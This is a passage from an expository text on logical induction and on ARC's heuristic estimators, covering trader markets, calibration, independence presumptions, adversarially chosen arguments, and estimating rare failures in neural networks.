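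The orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader can buy less and less as the price rises toward 30 cents, do nothing at 30, and sell more and more above that. It can't buy a whole share at any price below 30 cents and sell a whole share at 30 cents or above. Without this restriction, there might be no prices that keep the traders from profiting.

### What counts as exploiting the market

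Many sentences will stay unproved for a long time or forever, so nobody can say exactly what a trader's shares are worth. The criterion therefore uses their value in every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, makes everything on that day's list true, and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may be logically impossible. For example, a world in which a digit of pi has the wrong parity stays plausible until the deductive process has listed enough sentences to exclude it.

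Let W(T₁ + … + T_n) be the trader's total gain or loss in world W after n days. The trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

The lower bound excludes gamblers who keep raising their stakes to win back their losses. The reasoner breaks the criterion only if a trader's gains have no upper bound, so it can lose any finite amount. For example, a bookie who has computed the googolth digit of pi can take 50 cents from a reasoner whose price for "odd" is 0.5, and can repeat this for a thousand other digits.

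A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

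### A price that has to rise

Suppose 30.1% of the large numbers in a sequence begin with a 1, but a reasoner always prices "the first digit is 1" at $0.111. A trader buys one share for each number. A hundred shares cost $11.10 and pay about $30.10, so the trader gains about $19 per 100 sentences. Its losses are also limited, because the fraction of 1s can be below 11.1% only for a finite time if it settles at 30.1%. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at $0.111.

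Raising the price to 0.25 would reduce the gain to about $5 per 100 sentences, but the total would still grow without limit. At 0.40, a trader could sell shares and gain nearly $10 per 100. Prices must approach 0.301 to prevent unlimited gains from both buying and selling.

If the trader bought a share every day while the proofs fell further behind, it would hold more and more unsettled shares. In some plausible world all of them would be worthless, so its possible loss would have no limit. It can avoid this by waiting until the deductive process settles one sentence before it buys the next share. It then earns money more slowly, but its total earnings still have no upper bound.

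A price of 0.301 may also be wrong. Suppose half of the even-numbered terms in the sequence begin with a 1, but only 10.2% of the odd-numbered terms do. The average is still 30.1%, but a trader who buys shares only in the even-numbered terms gains about 20 cents per share on average. The prices must eventually alternate between about 0.50 for even-numbered terms and 0.10 for odd-numbered terms.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

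Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce a logical inductor for any deductive process. In slightly simplified form, the program works as follows.

1. List the traders. The program goes through every pair of a trading program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off a trading program that exceeds its limit. This list contains every efficient trader.
2. Cap their losses. Each trader gets a budget of $1. Before it trades, the program scales down its orders so that it can't be more than $1 behind in any plausible world. This doesn't hold back a good trader that needs $50, because a copy that trades at a hundredth of the size is also on the list.
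3. Combine them. The first trader's orders count with a weight of 1/2, the second's with 1/4, the third's with 1/8, and so on. One new trader joins each day, so there are only finitely many orders to add up.
4. Set the prices. On day n, the program looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out.

Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the combined trader never gains more than $1. If some trader on the list exploited the market, its possible gains would have no upper bound, and neither would its fixed share of the combined trader's gains. The other traders together can lose at most $1, so they couldn't cancel this out. The combined trader's possible gains would then have no upper bound either, which contradicts the $1 limit.

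The fourth step depends on suitable prices existing. For a single sentence, if a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, and its orders change continuously with the price, then at some price in between it does neither. For example, suppose the first trader treats the nine digits as equally likely and buys 0.111 − p shares when the price is p, where a negative number means selling. The second uses Benford's law and buys 0.301 − p shares. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, their orders cancel at a price of 0.174, the weighted average of 0.111 and 0.301.

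At that price, if 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1, the first trader loses about 0.8 cents per sentence and the second gains about 1.6 cents. After weighting, these amounts cancel, so the combined trader gains nothing. But the first trader's dollar runs out after about 125 sentences. Its orders then shrink to almost nothing, and the price moves to 0.301.

With many sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of others, so the program can't treat each sentence separately. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule that moves points around within a box leaves at least one point where it is. Here, a point in the box is a list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, but stops at 0 and 1. If a list of prices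 doesn't move, then for each sentence one of three things is true:

- The trader wants to trade nothing.
- The price is 1 and the trader wants to buy.
- The price is 0 and the trader wants to sell.

It can't profit from any of these, because nobody gains by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1, or by giving one away.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the point, and the exact prices might not be fractions. The program only needs to come close, because a small change in the prices changes the orders only slightly. It tries one list of fractions after another until the combined trader's possible gain is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. It can check each list by going through the finitely many ways the traded sentences could be true or false. The search must end, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

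### What every logical inductor learns

The main theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they apply to any logical inductor, not just this algorithm. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false.

**Prices converge.** For every sentence A, P_n(A) approaches a limit, P_∞(A). If the price kept swinging, a trader could make unbounded profits by buying low and selling high, without having to predict the swings. Convergence holds for any order in which a program might list the theorems of arithmetic, so a troll that controls the order can't move a sentence's price back and forth forever.

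**The limit is coherent.** P_∞ gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and it obeys the other laws of probability. If the price of a theorem stayed near 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem was on the list and then gain about 10 cents every day. P_∞ is uncomputable, like any coherent probabilities for arithmetic, but a program can compute the daily prices that approach it.

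A logical inductor can believe theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, and so on. Then P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day n, approaches 1, even if the proof of φ_n is far too long to appear on the deductive process's list by then. If the price were below 0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of them, wait for the proof, make at least a cent, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who was strict about proof. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before verifying it.

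For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always will. For each particular n, we can still prove that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 by running it on n. A logical inductor will come to expect one of these outputs on input n by day n, even though running the program may take far longer. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a similar use, in which a program must estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before it can prove the answer.

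However, the general statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input has a limiting probability below 1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain, even in the limit, of a statement its axioms can't prove. This violates Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of the general statement to approach 1 along with those of its instances. A computable reasoner has to give up some desirable property here, and giving up Gaifman's condition lets it keep learning from examples about each new case.

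**Related sentences get consistent prices.** The reasoner may be unable to tell whether the n-th output is 0, 1 or 2, but the sum of the three prices on day n approaches 1. The same is true of more complicated relationships. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually sum to about 3, even if the reasoner can't tell which three are true.

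**Prices of unpredictable sentences approach the frequency of true ones.** Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true ones approaches p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection from it that an efficient trader could make, with or without looking at the prices. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches p. If no efficient method predicts certain very remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" will approach 0.1 along the sequence, and each price will move to 0 or 1 when the digit becomes known.

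This settles the choice between the two first-digit rules if no efficient trader can tell the first digits of the arrow numbers from draws from Benford's law. The price for a 1 will then approach 0.301. In base 3, every number in the sequence begins with a 1, so the sentences are a list of theorems and the price will approach 1.

**Prices match frequencies in the long run.** Among sentences priced close to 0.8 on the relevant day, if the share of true ones settles down, it settles close to 80%. This property, called calibration, is weak by itself, because a reasoner could achieve it by pricing sentences it was sure of at 0.8 to make up for others that it overrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that if the average difference between price and truth settles on any infinite subsequence of sentences an efficient trader can select, it settles at zero.

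The condition about settling is necessary. Suppose the first sentence is a claim that some remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 are all the same claim about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.5. But by the end of each block, that block makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones swings between about 10% or less and 90% or more. A good reasoner will look badly calibrated most of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the share repeatedly returns close to 50%. If the reasoner learns whether each sentence in a selection is true before pricing the next, the average error does go to zero.

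Other theorems concern a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices, including those it will set later.

### Traders as rules and money as weight

Treating traders as reasoning rules, and their money as the weight the reasoner gives them, works well for the two first-digit rules but needs qualifying in general.

A rule that produces probabilities is easy to turn into a trader that buys when the price is below the rule's probability and sells when it is above. Many traders don't correspond to a rule of this kind. For example, a trader that buys shares in both A and "not A" whenever their prices add up to less than 1 pushes the sum toward 1 without estimating how likely A is. Suppose it buys 1 − a − b shares of each, where a and b are the two prices, and a second trader buys 0.301 − a shares of A. Their combined orders for both kinds of share are zero only when a is 0.301 and b is 0.699,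 so together they set a price for "not A" even though neither estimates its probability.

A trader's money is also only roughly a weight. The algorithm gives each trader a fixed starting weight, and winning doesn't automatically make its orders larger. Winning gives the trader more money to lose, but its program may or may not bet more as a result. In the earlier example, the equal-treatment trader kept betting at almost full size until its dollar had nearly run out, so its influence dropped late and quickly. A trader that always bets a fixed share of its money loses influence gradually as its money runs down.

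The price of a sentence depends on all these orders at once, so it can be hard to tell which rule was responsible for it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit that the way their algorithm updates beliefs "is not very transparent". A person can cite Benford's law as the reason for a probability of 0.301, but when a logical inductor arrives at 0.301, the only explanation is that a very long list of orders happens to cancel at that price.

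### When reweighting is the same as conditioning

In one special case, money moves between traders exactly as Bayesian conditioning moves probability between hypotheses. Suppose each trader assigns its own probability q to each sentence, and a trader with w dollars buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) shares at price p. This is the Kelly bet, which makes money grow fastest in the long run if q is correct. The orders cancel when p is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money. If the sentence turns out true, each trader's money is multiplied by q/p, and if it turns out false, by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the same factors.

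| | Equal treatment (0.111) | Benford's law (0.301) | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.206 |
| If the first number begins with a 1 | $26.94 | $73.06 | 0.250 |
| If it doesn't | $55.98 | $44.02 | 0.195 |
| After 100 numbers, 30 of which begin with a 1 | less than 1 cent | almost $100 | 0.301 |

A Bayesian who started with a probability of 1/2 for each rule would have the same percentages in every row.

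The equivalence fails when traders may decline to bet. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the reasoner might learn, because its weight depends on how well it predicted each result. A trader can choose to bet only on the first digits of powers of 3, and it then neither gains nor loses on anything else. One could restore the equivalence by treating a trader that doesn't bet as agreeing with the current price. But then its "hypothesis" depends on all the other traders' bets, so nobody could have written it down beforehand as a description of how the sentences would turn out.

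Traders can also make money without predicting whether a sentence is true. The trader that forces prices to converge buys low and sells high, and it may never hold a share until the sentence is settled. Because such a trader would profit from repeated swings in price, a logical inductor avoids the endless swings of the Bayesian who considered only two biased coins when the coin was fair. If successive digits of pi are pseudorandom, with odd and even equally common, the price of "odd" must approach 0.5.

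In the example about primes, a market breaks rigidity. Suppose the prices treat "N is prime" as independent of D, the statement that none of 2, 3 and 5 divides N. Then "N is prime and D holds" costs 0.116 cents, and "N is prime and D fails" costs 0.318 cents. Suppose also that no trader that has joined so far can test numbers of this size for primality.

Now a trader with the missing connection built in buys the first kind of share and sells the second, for one number after another. The shares it sells never pay out, and the shares it buys pay $1 in 0.434% of cases, so it gains an average of about 0.318 cents on each share it buys or sells. It can keep gaining until the prices reach 0.434 cents and 0, respectively. By then, the probability that N is prime given D has risen from 0.43% to 1.63%, just as it did when the reasoner revised its rule, although nobody has learned whether D holds for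 the current N.

The list of traders resembles the larger prior a Bayesian might propose, in that every efficient rule, including the trader with the correction, is on it from the start and joins the market in turn. Logical induction therefore doesn't explain how anyone thinks of a new rule. But unlike the hypotheses in a prior, traders can abstain, react to prices that other traders have influenced, and be rewarded for fixing an inconsistency before anyone knows the truth. A logical inductor also generally doesn't update by conditioning from one day to the next.

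### Does the order of the traders matter more than the criterion?

In a LessWrong discussion, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic called Rob argues that the criterion rules out too little. On any given day, the algorithm has considered only finitely many traders, and the order in which they join is arbitrary. If someone changed the program to stop adding traders after some enormous number, Rob argues, almost all the paper's guarantees would fail, but nobody alive today would ever see a different price. He concludes that the quality of the algorithm's prices in practice must depend on the order of the traders and how the algorithm combines them, neither of which is part of the criterion. Similarly, trying every fraction in an arbitrary order will converge on the root of an equation, but it is a poor way to find one.

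Vadim, defending the result in the same discussion, replies that Bayesian reasoning has the same feature. How fast a Bayesian learns depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, and no method can spot a complicated pattern as quickly as a simple one. The natural solution is to order the traders by the length of their programs, so that simple patterns come first. Vadim adds that stopping the list matters less than Rob suggests. To bring the prices of a particular sequence of theorems to within, say, 0.01 of 1, the program needs only one suitable trader, so the list only has to be long enough to include that trader.

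He also points out that a construction of this kind limits the number of mistakes. In the simplified algorithm above, the combined trader gains at most $1 and all the other traders together lose less than $1, so the trader in place k can never gain more than 2^(k+1) − 1 dollars. The table applies this to a trader that gains 19 cents per sentence, like the one that bought first-digit shares at 11.1 cents.

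| Place on the list | Weight | Most it can gain | Sentences before the mispricing must end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $3 | about 16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $2,047 | about 11,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about $2.1 billion | about 11 billion |

These numbers support both of them. The algorithm eventually gets things right, and it also limits the total loss from ignoring each rule. But the limit depends so heavily on the rule's place in the order that a good rule in place 30 is useless to anyone who must decide within a lifetime. Rob accepts that results about a particular good order would be interesting, and says they would determine whether the method is any good in practice. Vadim knows of no such results. He also doesn't know whether two programming languages, which would put the traders in different orders, would lead to similar prices.

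A different objection is that the criterion is too strict, because it rejects P_∞, the probabilities that prices satisfying it approach. Suppose the language has infinitely many extra yes-or-no symbols about which the axioms imply nothing. There are 2^m ways to answer the first m of them, and coherent prices for these combinations add up to 1, so at least one has a price of 1/2^m or less. If a reasoner could start with P_∞, its prices would never change. A trader could then go through all the combinations for every m, buying $1 of shares in one and selling them the next day to buy the next. It would always sell for what it paid, so it would never risk more than $1. But when it held a combination priced at 1/2^m or less, its shares could be worth at least 2^m dollars. Since m can be as large as we like, the trader's possible gains are unlimited, so even coherent prices fail the criterion if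 they never change.

A logical inductor avoids this problem because its prices respond to orders, so the trader can't count on selling at the price it paid. The result seems odd if the criterion is meant to recognize good final beliefs, but less so if it is meant to describe a reasoner who is still learning. Sam Eisenstat has reportedly done most of the work on an unpublished proof that relaxing the criterion makes little difference. Constant prices can satisfy a weaker version, but any method that satisfies the weaker version for every deductive process also satisfies the original.

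### What its conditional prices are worth

A logical inductor also has conditional probabilities, although it doesn't use them to update. On day n, the price of A given B is P_n(A and B) divided by P_n(B). Early on, this ratio can exceed 1. If the prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for these sentences, "A and B" might have a price of 0.12 and B a price of 0.01, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 1 and also set it to 1 when the price of B is 0.

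Even so, they prove that the conditional prices of a logical inductor form another logical inductor, for the original axioms with B added. Starting from pure logic and conditioning on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day also produces a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The learning theorems therefore all still hold after conditioning on a new assumption. The conditional prices describe what the reasoner would think if B were an axiom, not how its prices change from one day to the next.

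The guarantee means little when B is false and refutable. Mathematicians can sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, for example that certain elliptic curves now known to be modular would not be. For a logical inductor, the price of "Fermat's Last Theorem is false" approaches 0. The price may be positive on every actual day, so the ratio can exist, but the theorem about conditioning doesn't constrain its values. Once the deductive process has refuted B, no plausible world contains both B and the listed theorems, so no trader can make any further gain by the criterion's measure, and any prices would satisfy the criterion.

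Garrabrant and colleagues describe both this case and the problem of old evidence as "interesting but unclear". They prove nothing about how much a theory's probability should rise when someone discovers that it explains an already known fact, as general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

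## Can the arguments behind an estimate be listed and revised one by one?

Unlike a logical inductor, a mathematician who makes an estimate can usually say which argument to drop if somebody finds a mistake. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI safety, has been trying to describe this kind of reasoning precisely. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best estimate based on those arguments. They know of no program that does this well.

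A heuristic estimator is modelled on a proof checker, a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". The estimator instead reads a statement and a list of heuristic arguments, and it must give a number even when the list is empty. Like a proof checker, it doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimate is only as good as the list. It needs the whole list because a reasonable heuristic argument can be overturned by a later one, whereas a valid proof is final as long as the axioms are consistent. Heuristic arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but Neyman observes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that few people have tried to formalise the rules for them.

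### The presumption of independence

The basic rule is to treat two things as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. If nothing is known about how A and B are related, the estimate for "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B. This rule is hard to avoid if you have to give a number, since there is no reason to guess that A makes B more likely rather than less. The mathematician Terence Tao stated nearly the same rule in 2012.

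A random whole number x near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime with a probability of about 1/230, and so is x + 2. If the list of arguments is empty, the estimated probability that both are prime is 1/230 squared, or about 1.9 in 100,000.

Small primes give reasons to revise this estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, the probability that 2 divides neither would be 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so the correct probability is 1/2 and the estimate doubles. For 3, independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. But 3 divides neither number only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has a probability of 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Each larger prime lowers it a little more.

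| Primes whose effect is on the list | Latest correction | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.89 |
| 2 | × 2 | 3.77 |
| 2, 3 | × 3/4 | 2.83 |
| 2, 3, 5 | × 15/16 | 2.65 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | × 35/36 | 2.58 |
| All primes | | 2.49 |

Together the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32. Someone who stops after the argument about 2 is further from the final figure than someone who has heard no arguments. The final figure agrees with counts of actual twin primes, but it too is unproved, and a proof seems far off.

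The reasoner who had never connected primality with small factors was also presuming, without saying so, that the two were independent. In a heuristic estimator, anyone can add that connection to the list of arguments or remove it.

The same method can go badly wrong. For x and x + 1, the first estimate of the chance that both are prime is also 1.9 in 100,000, until somebody points out that one of the two numbers must be even. If one misses this and treats different values of x as independent, the method assigns probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many such pairs are both prime, as it does for twin primes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore separate two sources of uncertainty. The estimate allows for chance, such as an unusually small number of twin primes in some range, but not for connections that nobody has noticed, so a probability of 1 from this method doesn't justify betting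 everything on the answer.

### A run of revisions where the answer is known

Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful test because it has been proved. For fourth powers, the estimator needs the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. One can count how many numbers in a range are fourth powers and how many are sums of two fourth powers, and then presume that the two properties are unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu get 2.8% this way and then revise it:

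- Checking a = 6, with b no larger than a, turns up no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- Multiplying a solution through by any number gives another solution, so only numbers without a common factor need counting. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, so they coincide more often. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which also makes coincidences more likely. The estimate rises to 2.2%.

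There are no solutions, so the last two arguments moved the estimate the wrong way even though both are valid. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the estimate to about 0.01%.

The method does worse for cubes, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The method leaves out an argument based on a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Closer study shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

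In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The method predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread solutions here too, and this time it is right. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The first estimates for cubes and for Euler's equation look much the same, so they don't show which one will turn out to be wrong.

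None of these arguments generalises from examples. When a calculation shows that one term of a long sum is 1 higher than expected, this kind of estimator raises the total by 1. A person who predicts the next first digit by counting earlier ones would also raise their expectations for the other terms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the first kind of reasoning deductive and the second inductive, and they accept that realistic reasoning needs both. They concentrate on the deductive kind partly because it seems simpler and partly because it suggests why a statement is true. A logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above, though it could learn to rely on such arguments after they had succeeded.

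### An estimator whose arguments are pairs

Their most developed estimator works on arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications. It estimates a circuit's average output when the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In a simplified version, each argument is a pair of values in the circuit whose covariance the estimator should track. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

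Suppose the circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

1. With an empty list, the program tracks only averages. The first bracket averages 0 and the second averages 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0.
2. The list then directs the program to the pairs that involve z₂. The covariance of z₂ with itself is 1, so its covariance with 1 + z₂ is also 1.
3. z₁ is unrelated to the second bracket, so the covariance of the two brackets is 1 as well.
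4. The new estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

The program sets every covariance that isn't on the list to 0. It combines two lists by using every pair that appears on either. A fuller version, called cumulant propagation, also tracks connections among three or more values that don't reduce to connections between pairs.

Setting the unlisted connections to 0 can produce impossible results. Let X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the list gives a covariance of 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z, but none for X and Z. The program's estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The missing covariance must be at least 0.62 given the other two. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

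That repair works for pairs of values, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no repair for connections among three or more values that avoids an exponential increase in running time. Reporting 0 whenever the estimate is negative would discard information, and the estimate for the whole expression would no longer equal the sum of the estimates for its parts.

### Six properties that no known estimator has together

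Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator to have these properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant (linearity).
- If somebody proves that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at 0 or above, whatever else is on the list (respect for proofs).
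- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

Cumulant propagation has all of these except respect for proofs. Another estimator accepts only proved upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between them. It respects proofs, but its estimates of several quantities may not add up to its estimate of their sum. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

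No one has found an estimator that satisfies all six properties, or shown that the properties conflict. Whether one exists is also not a fully precise question, because the conditions about irrelevant and unconnected quantities have so far been stated only informally.

Even an estimator with all six properties would be of little use for a statement that no argument bears on. Christiano, Neyman and Xu conjecture that, for any true statement, a good deductive estimator could find an argument that makes it plausible. They draw their evidence from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Many decades later, mathematicians had a heuristic explanation. Primes and powers of primes together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder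 of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think that most well-studied patterns now have explanations of this kind, but they concede that without a formal estimator they are relying on their own judgement of what counts as an explanation.

### Errors the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This principle resembles the requirement that a reasoner's current probability for a statement equal the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later.

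One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is estimated as 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the list Π, and let Π′ be a shorter list taken from Π. One version of the principle, iterated estimation, requires

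G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

With only the first digit on the list, the program's estimate of what it would return after the second proof should be 90.5. It will actually return 90, but the program can't predict from the list whether the number will rise or fall. A further condition, error orthogonality, requires that the error also be unpredictable from the program's estimates of other quantities. If the error tended to be positive whenever the program's estimate of the first digit was high, adding a multiple of that estimate would make the answer more accurate.

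A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation without improving any estimate. The program would only need to recognise any question about what it would return given a longer list of arguments, and answer with its current estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues leave open whether this trick would still work in an estimator that is also linear and respects proofs. The conditions also give little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the program's own code.

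They therefore tried measuring errors against the true values and averaging them over many similar quantities. Suppose the quantity is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ can predict. Linear regression, the standard way to find the best weighted sum of several predictors, would add the missing 2c₁. In principle, regression could combine the estimates from any list of arguments so that none of those estimates predicts the remaining error.

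Merging arguments by regression is difficult because it requires knowing how far they overlap. One test problem from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues is to find the average product of several related bell-curve quantities. The answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, so four quantities give three terms and twenty give 654,729,075. An argument can add up a large, orderly group of these terms quickly, but merging two such arguments by regression requires the number of terms they share. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that finding this number is at least as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They conjecture that no efficient method, whether or not it uses regression, can merge the two arguments accurately. An approximate merge is feasible if the arguments don't overlap too much,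 but whether it is feasible in general is an open question.

Their other test was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row and column. Regression on three simple predictors had the required accuracy, but it sometimes gave a negative estimate for a table of positive numbers. A natural formula that avoids this lacked the required accuracy. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that measuring errors in this way is unlikely to succeed, and ask whether any other formal version of the principle would fit what people expect of a good estimator.

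Listing arguments is easy. These results show that the main obstacle to revising them one by one is that the effect of a new argument depends on what it shares with those already on the list. Working out what two arguments share can be harder than evaluating either one alone.

### Someone else chooses the arguments

The main objection is that whoever selects the arguments can mislead the estimator without using any false ones, much as a troll can mislead a reasoner with true theorems. Suppose a sum has 300 unknown terms, each with a 1/3 chance of being 2 and a 2/3 chance of being −1, so the estimate starts at 0. In fact, 100 terms are 2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is also 0. Someone who reveals only the 2s can raise the estimate to 200.

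Hearing from both sides doesn't solve this. If two debaters take turns, one revealing a 2 and the other a −1, the estimate reaches 100 before the first debater runs out of 2s. In an infinite sum whose terms shrink slowly enough, neither debater ever runs out of terms, and the estimate can grow without limit even though the true total is finite. Proved bounds don't guarantee that the estimate settles either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but whose estimate somebody could push back and forth forever between values near −1 and values near 1.

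They concede part of the objection. They hold that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody picked the arguments to mislead. If somebody did, a reader also has to consider how that person chose them. For example, if someone who wanted the highest possible estimate could find only a weak argument, that is evidence for a lower number. A heuristic estimator can't use this evidence, because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from.

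They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. For the number of twin primes up to some limit, they expect that one good argument could keep the estimate near its present value no matter what other arguments anyone added to the list. They make this a test that a successful estimator should pass, and say their goal would be impossible if subtler selection of arguments could upset estimates of arbitrary quantities. This is a fair answer for twin primes, where a large revision would greatly surprise number theorists. But nobody has yet specified which quantities are well behaved, so it is hard to know how much the answer covers.

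### Estimates for neural networks

The group is ultimately interested in neural networks. Developers mostly judge a network by running it on examples, which reveals little about failures too rare to appear in them. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits, reasoning from the circuit's structure can take exponentially less time. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan requires an estimator that stays reliable against an adversary, so the problem of selected arguments would matter there too.

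More recent work judges estimators by comparing them with sampling. Neyman and co-authors proposed in 2025 that an algorithm working from a system's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating the same quantity. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the group's work, presents the sampling version of this conjecture as a possible formal definition of understanding a network's mechanism. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the algorithm's input is an explanation of the network in a formal language. This explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

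*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that uses no samples and estimates the average error of some simple networks much more efficiently than sampling does. The networks are wide, have random weights because they haven't been trained, and compute each layer's values from weighted sums of the previous layer's. The Alignment Research Center has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks. An algorithm can make these estimates efficiently without being able to combine an arbitrary list of arguments, so the problem that Christiano, Neyman and Xu posed in 2022 is still open.

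## Can a reasoner assign probabilities to its own probabilities and trust its later ones?

A reasoner that revises its own rules needs opinions about its own probabilities. It may suspect they are too high, or expect another hour of calculation to improve them. But it can't know its own probabilities exactly, because that would lead to a contradiction.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "the reasoner gives G a probability below 1/2". Any language that can describe programs contains sentences like this, constructed in the same way as the sentence about the sorter's own output. Suppose the reasoner always knows with certainty which probabilities it assigns.

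- If it gives G a probability below 1/2, say 0.4, it is certain that G's probability is below 1/2. That is what G states, so it is certain of G and should give it probability 1.
- If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false and should give it probability 0.

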